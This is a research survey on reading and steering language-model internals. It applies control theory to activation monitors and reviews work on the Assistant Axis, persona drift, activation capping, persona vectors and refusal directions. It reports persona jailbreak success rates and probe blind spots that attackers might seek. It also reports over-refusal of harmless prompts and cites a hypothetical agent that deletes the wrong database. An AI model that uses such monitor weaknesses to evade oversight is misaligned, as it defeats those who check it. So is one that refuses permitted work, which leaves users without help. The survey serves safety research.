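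For any one kind of transition, a single variable, the committor, is always enough in theory. It is the probability that a molecule will reach the gauche state before it returns to the anti state, given the current positions of all its atoms. A model that uses only the committor gives exactly the right rate. But calculating it means solving an equation in all the original coordinates, a computation that Sule and colleagues call prohibitive. The equivalent for an AI agent would be the probability that its current run ends in a breach before it finishes safely. An overseer who had that number would need little else, but getting it could be as hard as the whole problem of oversight.

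### Discarded variables return as memory and noise

Averaging is an approximation, but it is sometimes possible to remove a variable exactly. In the system from the start of this section, the equation for y can be solved in terms of the past values of x. Putting the solution into the equation for x gives:

dx/dt = x − x × M(t) − x × y(0) × exp(−t/e)

M(t) = (1/e) × ∫₀ᵗ exp(−(t − s)/e) × x(s)² ds

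M(t) is a weighted average of past values of x², with weights that fade over a time of about e. With e = 0.01, the average covers such a short time that it is practically equal to the current x², and we recover the earlier reduced equation. With e = 1, it covers the whole time x has been moving, so predicting x requires its history. The last term depends on y(0), the starting value of the discarded variable. An observer who sees only x doesn't know y(0), so its effect looks like an unexplained disturbance.

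Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig found in the 1960s that the exact equation for a few of a system's variables has, in general, the same three parts: a term for their present values, a memory of their past values, and a term that depends on the unknown starting state of the other variables. When there are many other variables, this last term usually looks like random noise.

Dropping variables therefore does not remove their influence. Modellers can keep the memory term, which makes the equation hard to simulate, or train a network with memory to imitate that term. If the memory is short, they can also average out the influence. A monitor can therefore learn much more from the recent history of a few variables than from their latest values.

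### Large variation can be irrelevant

Machine-learning researchers more often choose variables by how much they vary. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. An analyst typically keeps enough directions to account for a chosen share of the total variance, such as 99%. No other set of that many directions reconstructs the data with a smaller average squared error.

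That guarantee covers the data, but not whether the reduced model keeps the information we need from them. Suppose a system has two modes. Mode A has variance 100 and no effect on the output, while mode B has variance 1 and completely determines the output. Mode A accounts for just over 99% of the variance, so the analyst keeps it and drops mode B. The reduced model then reproduces the system's state almost perfectly but contains no information about its output.

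Subject, language and style could easily account for most of the variation in a language model's activations, and honesty for very little. The few directions that capture most of the variation might then miss honesty. There is also evidence that training follows a low-dimensional path, but the few directions in which the parameters move most need not be those that change the behaviour of interest.

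Balanced truncation, which Bruce Moore introduced in 1981, avoids the trap by also asking how much each direction affects the output. It applies to linear systems of the form:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the list of all n variables, u the inputs and y the outputs. The constant matrices A, B and C describe how the variables affect each other, where the inputs enter and what the outputs measure. The system must also be stable, meaning that the effect of any brief input dies away.

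The method calculates two matrices, called Gramians:

W_c = ∫₀^∞ exp(At) B Bᵀ exp(Aᵀt) dt

W_o = ∫₀^∞ exp(Aᵀt) Cᵀ C exp(At) dt

W_c measures how strongly the inputs excite each direction. If the inputs are pure random noise, it is also the covariance matrix of the variables, which is the only thing principal component analysis uses. W_o measures how strongly each direction affects the output. There is always a choice of coordinates that makes the two matrices equal, with numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere (after removing any directions that the inputs cannot excite or that do not affect the output). A direction gets a large σ only if the inputs excite it and it affects the output. Keeping the r directions with the largest σ gives a reduced model with a guaranteed error:

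size of output error ≤ 2 × (σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ) × size of input

Size here means the square root of the total squared signal over time. The bound holds for every possible input, including the worst one.

In the two-mode example, suppose both modes decay at a rate of 1, each has its own random input, and the output is the value of mode B. Mode A scores 100 on the first matrix and 0 on the second, so its σ, the square root of their product, is 0. Mode B scores 1 and 0.5, so its σ is 0.71. Dropping mode A causes no error in the output, while dropping mode B can cause an error of up to 1.41 times the size of the input, and some inputs produce errors arbitrarily close to that limit.

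Balanced truncation guarantees the small model's accuracy only for the inputs and outputs that the analyst has listed, and it doesn't check that the list is complete. If mode A also drove a second output missing from C, the calculation would still give the mode a σ of 0 and discard it with an error bound of zero. It would also discard a direction that none of the listed inputs can excite, even if an unlisted input could.

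### Reading a chosen quantity

An overseer may care about quantities it can't measure directly. In *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022) studied when sensors elsewhere in a linear system are enough to infer them. The sensors measure y = Cx, where x is the system's state, and the overseer wants z = Fx, where F picks out the target quantities. The system is functionally observable if the sensor readings over some finite time, together with the known inputs, determine z.

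The test starts from the observability matrix O, which stacks the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹. With no input, Cx is what the sensors read, CAx is how fast the readings change, and CA²x is how fast that change is itself changing. Each row of O is therefore a combination of variables that someone could work out from the sensor record. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The condition is:

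rank of O with the rows of F added = rank of O

The target must be a combination of quantities that can be recovered from the sensor readings. Recovering every variable would require O to have rank n, a far stricter condition.

In a four-variable example adapted from the same paper, x₁ and x₂ stay constant. Their sum sets the rate of change of x₃, and x₃ sets the rate of change of x₄, which is the only variable the sensor reads. The rate at which the reading changes gives x₃, and the rate at which x₃ changes gives x₁ + x₂. The readings can't determine x₁ or x₂ separately, because starting values of 1 and 4 produce the same record as 4 and 1. The sensor is therefore enough if danger depends on the sum, but not if it depends on x₂ alone, however long the overseer watches.

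Estimating only the variables that matter can take far fewer measurements than estimating all of them. In the metabolic networks that Montanari and colleagues analysed, recovering the level of every metabolite would require monitoring 8–16% of them. If only 1% of the metabolites mattered, sensors on 0.17–0.24% of the network would be enough to recover their levels.

The overseer then needs a way to estimate the target from sensor readings. An observer is a small auxiliary system that does this by running alongside the real one and taking in its readings until its estimate converges on the target. To work out how the target is changing, it usually has to estimate some extra variables too. Tracking a hidden quantity over time therefore depends on a form of closure, and the design procedure adds variables until they and the sensor readings together determine how the variables change.

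The number of extra variables varies widely. In a ten-variable example with two sensors, an observer for one target needed to estimate only two variables, while a standard observer for the whole system had to estimate eight. With one sensor removed, the target's observer had to estimate seven. In the worst case, the observer has to be nearly as large as the system.

Results for whole systems do not always carry over to chosen quantities. Engineers have two standard tests for whether sensors reveal a system's full state, and the two always agree. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, show that the tests can disagree when applied to only some quantities. In one example, x₃ is constant and drives x₂, which drives x₁, and the sensor reads x₃, so nothing about x₂ reaches the sensor. The rank test above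 correctly reports that x₂ is unreadable, but the second test, which checks the system one eigenvalue at a time, wrongly reports that it is readable. Montanari and colleagues also identify the systems for which the second test is reliable.

### Steering a chosen quantity

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Target control of complex networks*, asked the matching question about control. A system is target controllable if some input can bring the chosen quantities z = Fx to any desired values in a finite time. With r targets, the condition is:

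rank of [FB, FAB, FA²B, …, FAⁿ⁻¹B] = r

The matrix B describes where the inputs act, AB describes where their effects go next, and so on. F keeps only the effects on the targets. A rank of r means the inputs can set each target independently of the others.

Gao and colleagues' rule of thumb for networks without loops is that one input can control a set of targets if each lies a different number of steps away from it. Two targets at the same distance receive copies of the same signal, so the input cannot move one without moving the other.

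Controlling every variable in their seven-variable example takes three inputs, but a single input can control five of them. In a simulation, that input brought the five from 0 to 10 by the deadline. The other two ended up at other values because the condition doesn't restrict them. The single input swung by hundreds of units and some variables passed 100 on the way, whereas the three inputs used for full control stayed in single digits. The condition guarantees only that the targets will have the right values at one moment, and doesn't limit disruption before then. Steering a language model can have similar side effects, as when increasing sycophancy made the model's text incoherent.

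Reading a chosen quantity is in one sense harder than steering it. For whole systems, reversing every arrow in a network turns a test for one into a test for the other, but this symmetry fails for the chosen quantity x₂ in Montanari and Duan's four-variable example. In the original network, x₁ and x₂ both drive x₃, which drives x₄, so an overseer measuring x₄ has to separate the effect of x₂ from that of x₁. With the arrows reversed, an input at x₄ drives x₃, which drives both x₁ and x₂. The input can bring x₂ to any value, and it doesn't matter that x₁ changes too.

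A rank test determines whether a system can be steered, but not how hard it is to steer. *Energy scaling of targeted optimal control of complex networks* (Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino, 2017) measures this difficulty as control energy, the total squared input over time. In a three-variable network with one input, bringing all three variables to 1 took 382 units of energy. Bringing only one of them to 1 took 66.3 units, about a sixth as much.

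The worst case is the combination of target values, among those of a given overall size, that takes the most energy to reach. This energy is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the part of the controllability Gramian that corresponds to the targets. A theorem about eigenvalues shows that dropping a target never makes μ smaller, so the worst-case energy never increases.

In experiments with simulated networks of 500 variables, and with real food webs, circuits, metabolic networks and social networks, the worst-case energy needed for control fell roughly exponentially as the researchers reduced the targets from all the variables to a tenth of them. The energy fell most in sparse networks with a few highly connected hubs, which also take the most energy to control in full.

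This is encouraging for steering a few quantities, but the conditions were favorable. The networks were linear and stable, and in most simulations about half of the variables had their own input. The researchers also had to use high-precision arithmetic, because some of the networks were so close to uncontrollable that ordinary arithmetic would have failed. An engineer with imprecise actuators could not expect the same results.

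### What a neural network would have to satisfy

An overseer who wanted guarantees like these for a language model, using a few projections of its activations, would have to establish four things:

1. Closure: the projections and the incoming text determine the next values of the projections, because the influence of everything else is negligible, short-lived or predictable from them.
2. Readout: two states that differ in how dangerous they are never produce the same record of projections.
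3. Steering: the available interventions can bring the projections into a safe range without pushing other variables somewhere harmful.
4. Coverage: the listed outputs include every important failure, and the listed inputs include everything that could cause one.

The theorems above don't show that a language model meets any of these four conditions, even though its developer can record every activation.

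Closure is in doubt for language models because the effect of earlier input may not fade. Balanced truncation requires the effect of any brief input to die away, and time-scale separation requires the fast variables to settle. A language model's output can depend on any earlier token still in its context window, so an instruction from 50,000 tokens ago may have no visible effect until it determines the next action. Slow features alone don't establish closure, because the other activations must also follow them. Researchers can test this on a sample of conversations by checking whether the other activations improve a forecast of the projections that already uses the projections' own history. If they don't, that would support closure for conversations like those in the sample.

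The readout and steering tests assume a linear system, but a language model is nonlinear. Engineers often handle nonlinear systems by treating them as linear near a resting state. Montanari and Duan's team did this with a simulated power grid, where their observers could detect falsified sensor data in about a quarter of a second. But engineers have to redesign the observer if a large disturbance sends the grid towards a different resting state. A language model has no obvious resting state, and its linear approximation changes with every input.

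A nonlinear theory of functional observability exists. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) defines the property much as the second condition does, by requiring that two different values of the target never produce the same measurements. The property is harder to check than to define. Montanari, Freitas and colleagues' *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) gives a test that applies only near a given state. Passing the test establishes the property there, but failing it doesn't rule the property out.

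They illustrate it with the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection. Measurements of the first variable over time always determine the second. They also determine the third, except when the first variable is zero, and near that point the reconstruction has large errors. The small system from earlier has a similar problem. Someone who watches x can usually calculate y as 1 − (dx/dt)/x, but at x = 0 the formula divides by zero, and x stays at zero whatever y does. A probe for a language model could similarly work on almost every input and fail in one small region. The failure would barely lower its average accuracy, and an attacker might search for that region.

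Open-ended inputs also undermine the guarantees. The error bound for balanced truncation holds for every input because the matrix B lists every route by which inputs can enter and the system responds to them linearly. The averaging used for molecules depends on knowing how often each hidden arrangement occurs, which can be calculated from physics for a molecule at a fixed temperature. No comparable law determines what users will type. If new users have different habits, the averages change, and the way the projections move may change too.

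The remaining obstacle is that researchers fit the variables after the fact. In control theory, F is given. An engineer knows that the target is the phase of a particular generator, and asks whether it can be determined from the sensor readings. The overseer of a language model has nearly perfect sensors, but nobody knows the F that computes from activations whether an answer is deceptive, so researchers estimate it from labelled examples. A rank test could show that the estimated quantity can be determined from a model's activations, but not that this quantity is deception.

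Perrier (2025) argues in the position paper *Out of Control* that research on aligning AI should make much more use of formal control theory, partly because current methods lack guarantees that generalise. The paper's worked example assumes that a model's safety score is a fixed linear function of its parameters plus random noise, and that the developer knows the function. Standard methods can then calculate how to adjust the parameters during training to keep the score near its target. For a real model, most of the work is in finding such a function and showing that it still holds on untested inputs.

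## Is the character a model adopts governed by a few directions?

To a useful extent, a few directions govern the character a model adopts. In the chat models researchers have examined, one direction tracks how far a model has moved from its usual helpful character, and pushing the activations along it changes how readily the model adopts a different one. But this direction leaves out a lot, including much of what determines whether the new character is dangerous.

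A language model first learns to continue text from all kinds of speakers. Post-training then makes it play one of them by default, a helpful AI assistant. Lu and colleagues, whose measurements of drift came up earlier, set out to locate this Assistant among the other characters a model can play.

### From 275 characters to one axis

The researchers worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose parameters anyone can download. With help from another AI model, they wrote a list of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and five instructions for playing each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 responses per role from each model. The questions, such as what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work, invite different answers from different characters.

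An AI judge sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI) and no role-play. The researchers then computed a role vector by averaging the residual-stream activations at the model's middle layer over all the tokens of a role's responses. Each role could have one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play, and the researchers dropped any vector based on fewer than ten responses.

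For the Assistant, they asked the same questions with no role, or with a bland instruction such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is a difference of averages:

Assistant Axis = average default activations − average of the full role-play vectors

Subtracting any two different averages gives an axis, so the existence of this one proves little. Principal component analysis of the role vectors alone, excluding the default Assistant, is more informative. The first component ran from bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The Assistant was 3% of the way in from one end of this component's range, but well inside the range on the other nine of the top ten components. The first component and the Assistant Axis also point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

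### How many dimensions?

Lu and colleagues call the space of these components persona space. They counted how many components it takes to explain 70% of the variance among role vectors, then repeated the whole procedure with 240 traits, such as "calm" and "petty", in place of roles.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% (roles) | Components for 70% (traits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
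| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

These counts are much smaller than the thousands of numbers in a residual stream, but they describe averages. Each role vector averages up to 1,200 answers, which removes most of the differences between individual answers. On 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. If so, an overseer who cares about character can ignore it. But something that explains little of the variance can still be important, as mode B was in the earlier example.

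The number of directions also depends on the 70% cut-off. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) gave about 2,000 personas to three smaller models and needed 200 to 500 components to keep 99% of the variance. It also estimated that neighbouring personas differ in 15 to 23 independent ways. Both figures can be right, because a curved surface with few dimensions can extend into many more, as a crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions. "A few directions" could therefore mean 4, 20 or 300, depending on how much detail the overseer needs and whether a linear approximation is good enough.

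Models also don't share all of these directions. The first component orders roles in nearly the same way in all three of Lu and colleagues' models, with correlations above 0.92. On the second component, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, but Gemma doesn't closely resemble either. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly perpendicular to both. An overseer could expect to find something like the first component in a new model, but would have to work out the others again.

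### Would other characters give other axes?

Principal component analysis can only find variation among the roles on the list. If all 275 roles were kinds of accountant, no component could separate accountants from ghosts. The actual list includes many roles such as ghost, bard and hive mind, which may be why the first component separates them from roles such as consultant.

The directions found can depend heavily on the choice of personas. The personas in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) include emotions, cultures and writing styles. Its top three components run from refusal to frustration, from Chinese to Indian culture, and from emoji to capital letters, and none of them is obviously an Assistant Axis.

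Other evidence is more favorable to the axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B from a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as between two of their own runs (0.969). So the axis doesn't depend on a few unusual roles. But a random sample keeps roughly the same mix of roles, so this result doesn't answer the objection, which is about the mix. Lu and colleagues' traits are a better test because they form a different list. The first component of the traits again has Assistant-like qualities such as conscientiousness at one end and flippancy or bitterness at the other.

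The default Assistant activations also do not always lie at one end of the first component. They did not in Llama 3.1 70B, an older relative of one of the three models, so Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of averages, which has the Assistant on one side by construction. The best reason to think the axis is more than a product of the list is that pushing activations along it changes how models respond to prompts that were not used to make it.

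### Pushing and reading

One test used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally play while describing themselves as AIs. Asked for its name while acting as a debugger, Qwen gave its real name and developer. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushed further, it took on the persona of C-17, who prayed to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also produced mystical, theatrical prose when pushed furthest, so moving along the axis changes the kind of behavior as well as its degree.

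Another test used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. They worked 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same requests without a character got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Pushing the models towards the Assistant cut the harmful answers substantially, mostly because the models offered something harmless instead. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts rather than vandalism. Pushing away from the Assistant raised the success rate only slightly, though it had little room to rise.

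Yoo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen with a different jailbreak in nine languages, which is good evidence that steering works. Steering the model towards the Assistant cut the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%, and steering it away raised the share to 57.7%.

Readout is weaker. Lu and colleagues had the models play each of the 275 roles for one turn, then made a harmful request on the next. The position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation. (This is the experiment in which the angel and the demon lay about equally far from the default.) However, positions at the Assistant end very rarely preceded a harmful answer, so a high reading was reassuring in this test. A low reading showed only that the model had left its usual character, not what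 had replaced it.

Even when the whole of persona space is used, distances between personas only modestly predict which ones behave alike. Xu and colleagues measured how personas behave in 150 situations, then compared one persona with a second that behaves much like it and a third that behaves very differently. The similar persona was closer in straight-line distance between activations about 61% to 62% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Measuring distance along the curved surface raised this to between 66% and 68%.

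### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every response, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues' alternative, activation capping, acts only when the projection onto the axis drops too low. Despite the name, it sets a floor, τ:

new h = h + v × max(τ − projection of h onto v, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. With a floor of 3.5, a projection of 2.6 is raised by 0.9, and a projection of 4 stays the same. One floor is enough because the Assistant is at the edge of persona space, so nearly all departures from it lower the projection.

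The researchers set the floor near the default Assistant's typical value, so capping still adjusts some ordinary responses. Capping a single layer did too little. The best settings capped eight adjacent layers out of 64 in Qwen and sixteen out of 80 in Llama. These settings cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

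That is an impressive tradeoff for such a simple rule, but the rule would be a poor sole defence. On models where these jailbreaks succeed at least 65% of the time, cutting the success rate by 60% still leaves at least a quarter of attempts working. The researchers also chose the settings using the same tests, so the rule could perform worse on new ones. None of the four capability tests includes fiction or role-play, where a floor on Assistant-like activity should impair performance the most.

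### A loose tether

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models towards one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it". Their main evidence is persona drift, the movement away from the default that they saw over conversations about therapy and philosophy. All three models drifted, whichever of three other AI models played the user. The projection fell when the user confided distress, demanded a distinctive authorial voice or pressed the model about its inner experience. Well-defined tasks, technical questions and requests for edits kept it high.

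The same messages can also return a model to the Assistant character. In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to play a broker of inside information who answered every unethical question. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the projection returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

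A post-trained model may still be able to adopt other characters because they were represented before post-training. When Gemma's base model, which has had no post-training, processed the post-trained model's role-play, its top three components closely matched the post-trained model's (cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Post-training seems to move a model within an existing space of characters more than it creates a new one.

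If a model's position can change this easily, an overseer would want to predict it, which is a question about closure. Lu and colleagues tried to predict the position after each of 15,000 user messages from the message alone. They explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than the previous position.

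I would not rely on that inference because the regression did not include the previous position.

A message also reveals its topic, and conversations about grief differ in position from conversations about debugging throughout. A proper test would compare forecasts made with and without the model's earlier positions.

A small experiment suggests that earlier positions on the axis do matter. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, took a conversation that had led Qwen to present itself as conscious. A model stores the results of its computations on earlier tokens and uses them as it writes. Beckmann and Butlin edited only the stored results for the model's own past tokens, shifting them along the axis by about 15%. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a ghost in the machine in all ten trials, and the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. This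 is one conversation with one model, but it shows that earlier positions can affect later answers, so a forecast would need to include them.

They also found that capping the activations while Qwen wrote its replies hardly changed the projections onto the axis when it processed the user's messages. On those tokens the axis may describe the user instead of the model's own character, so it matters which tokens an overseer reads.

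Models may drift more in coding than the short chats suggested. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long agentic coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they present themselves. Compressing the session's history did not reliably reverse the drift, but a single reminder of the intended character largely did.

### One direction per trait

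Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each one tracks a single trait, such as sycophancy, instead of distance from the Assistant. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one for "evil". A model answers questions that invite the trait, first with instructions to be evil and then with instructions to be the opposite. An AI judge discards answers that don't fit. The researchers then run the model under study on the remaining answers. The persona vector is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, as with the deception direction earlier.

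According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues found that such vectors predict, and can control, the personality changes that result from training on narrow data. The vectors can also be used to screen the data before training. A developer projects each training response and the model's own answer to the same prompt onto the vector, then looks for training responses that score much higher than the model's answer.

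Not every trait works like this. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested steering on 53 traits in two models, with a judge scoring each trait from 0 to 100. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were weak at first and grew by at least 10 points with steering, 24 were already strong, and one barely responded. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the corresponding counts were 18, 29 and 5, and the model refused to write the examples needed for "evil". An overseer can't learn much from the traits that were already strong, because they had little room to rise and the researchers steered only upwards.

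Directions can also interfere with one another. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In some pairs of steerable traits, each trait was more than 20 points weaker than when it was steered alone. An overseer who adjusts several vectors at once therefore cannot assume that their effects are additive.

The fact that a vector steers a model well doesn't show that it is the right one to monitor. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that steering vectors aren't unique when steering is weak enough for the model's response to be nearly linear. If later layers ignore some direction w, adding v + w has the same effect on the output as adding v, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well. Their projections still differ, because a projection onto v + w also picks up activity along w, which doesn't affect the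 output.

Persona vectors can also be used for preventative steering, which adds the evil vector during training on evil data and removes it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait so that training builds less of it into the parameters. In Grant and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heavy training on evil answers produced an evil score of 91.7 out of 100 without the vector and 33.3 with it. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the direction matters. But when the researchers removed the training signal along that direction, the protection weakened without disappearing, so part of it works in some other way.

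Preventative steering can also change behaviors it doesn't target. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used a hallucination vector while training the same Qwen model on hallucinated answers. At the highest strength, the hallucination rate was still 77.3%, but the success rate of a standard set of attacks had dropped from 72.3% to 4.4%. The vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. Some of this may be repair, since training on the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusal. With a sycophancy vector, the side effects were smaller and differed in direction between models and benchmarks. General ability barely changed in any of these results, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the side effects. Each result comes from a single run.

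### Beyond English and beyond role-play

Most of these directions come from English text. Yoo and colleagues built a separate Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains little of the Swahili result, because the axes from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886.

The English axis still steers the model fairly well in other languages. Pushing away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than pushing along the English one. The threshold set for English transfers much less well. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state lies below that threshold, so capping would alter everyday replies, especially in the languages with the least training text.

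*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that the same persona can be safe or dangerous depending on how someone induces it, so testing it with one method doesn't show whether it is safe under others.

A larger gap is harm that involves no change of character. Lu and colleagues tested capping on jailbreaks that assign the model a role and on conversations in which the model drifts. An agent that deletes the wrong database while remaining polite, methodical and eager to help might never leave the Assistant's end of the axis.

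## Is refusal one variable or many?

Pushing a model's activations along a single direction can make the model refuse all kinds of requests more often. But a refusal can have several internal causes, and the push does not distinguish between them.

Refusal is the most closely studied test of whether one variable can control a safety behaviour. It is easier to score than character, which the Assistant Axis tracks, because most replies either answer a request or decline it. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations mediates its refusal of harmful requests. Later studies have confirmed part of that account but found the rest to be more complicated.

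Refusal can be both one variable and many, as in this toy model. Suppose a chatbot computes three numbers for each request: a for how harmful it looks, b for how much information is missing, and c for how far it exceeds the chatbot's abilities. The chatbot refuses when a + b + c is above 1. The sum alone determines whether it refuses, but you can't tell from a sum of 1.2 which of the three numbers was responsible.

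Adding 0.4 to a, b or c has the same effect on refusals, because each raises the sum by 0.4 for every request. Raising every sum equally can't change the order in which requests cross the threshold. If a harmful request scores 0.8 and a harmless one 0.9, no such increase will make the model refuse the harmful request without also refusing the harmless one.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for separate refusal directions in three chat models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters. They sorted prompts from four benchmarks into 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover prompts that ask for something the model can't do, such as transcribing audio, or that treat it as a person ("Why did you hit me?").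 Two cover requests that are incomplete or have no determinable answer. The last comes from a benchmark for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

For each category, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activations on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts that the model should not simply comply with. Fresh samples from the same category gave almost the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. Between categories, the similarity in Gemma 2 9B was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though it reached 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes and fell to −0.06 between incomplete requests and the over-refusal benchmark.

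The method could produce a cosine similarity of 0.5 between two categories even if they shared no mechanism. Ten of the 11 categories share one pool of harmless prompts, so their directions start from about the same point. If the averages for harmless prompts, hate speech and incomplete requests were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two would then meet at 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. So although the similarities are good evidence that the categories differ, they only weakly support a shared mechanism.

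Subject matter doesn't fully explain the differences. Politics and law, for example, came up in all 11 categories. The researchers also rewrote safety prompts to keep their topics but invite a refusal based on inability. Steering along a direction rebuilt from these prompts raised refusals of that kind from 6 to 26 out of 50. The effect varied, and two of the six kinds of rewriting had none.

### The same trade-off in every direction

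Joad and colleagues tested steering on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refuses half of each. Strongly steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones. Accuracy stayed at about 50% because refusal is correct only for the harmful prompts, which make up half of the test.

Any steering strong enough to make a model refuse everything would produce this pattern, so the results at moderate strength are more informative. Steering along the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. Steering twice as hard along the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person made it refuse 100% and 66%. The two directions needed different strengths to reach nearly the same trade-off, which can also happen in the toy model.

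The figures for weak steering are harder to trust. They put over-refusal at 20% to 29%, well below the 50% expected from the test set without steering, and steering towards refusal should not lower that rate. The one clear exception at high strength was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B-Chat, which left both refusal rates near 50%.

The choice of direction does affect how a model refuses. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma steered along the direction for incomplete requests said that it didn't understand and needed more context. Steered along the direction for unsupported requests, it said that it was a text-based AI without a body. An AI judge sorted 25 refusals per direction by the reason they gave. In Gemma, every refusal from the unsupported direction cited inability, and 76% of those from the incomplete direction cited unclear requests. The pattern was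 weaker in the other two models, where the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into thousands of features, to explain the common trade-off. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each fired on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered. They then averaged the directions of the category's top ten features to get a new steering direction, which again raised refusal and over-refusal together. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

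The researchers conclude that refusals share a core of reusable features, and that a long tail of specialised ones shapes how the model refuses. The core features respond to many kinds of harmful or prohibited requests, while the specialised ones respond to, for example, requests for exact predictions, drawings or harassment. Each refusal direction would then be a different mixture of these features, with a large share from the core.

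The size of the core is uncertain. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. The paper also reports that 878 to 893 features appear in all 11 lists, depending on the layer, but that can't be right, because every pair would then share at least 878. Lists of 1,000 may also overstate the overlap. Few features fire at any one token, so many of those listed could be features that hardly distinguish refusals from answers.

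The core also doesn't account for every refusal. Suppressing a direction built from safety prompts removed most refusals on safety grounds but left many refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests.

### Cones of directions

Averages are only one way to find a direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal. They looked for whole regions of such directions, called concept cones:

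r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular to one another, and every r in the cone should control refusal. In the toy model, the directions for a, b and c span a three-dimensional cone, because any mixture of them with no negative weights raises the sum. A mixture with negative weights may not raise it. For example, raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged.

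The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in a cone had little effect, especially in smaller models. The earlier point that steering vectors aren't unique relied on adding directions that have no effect alone. In a cone, however, each of the perpendicular vectors should control refusal on its own.

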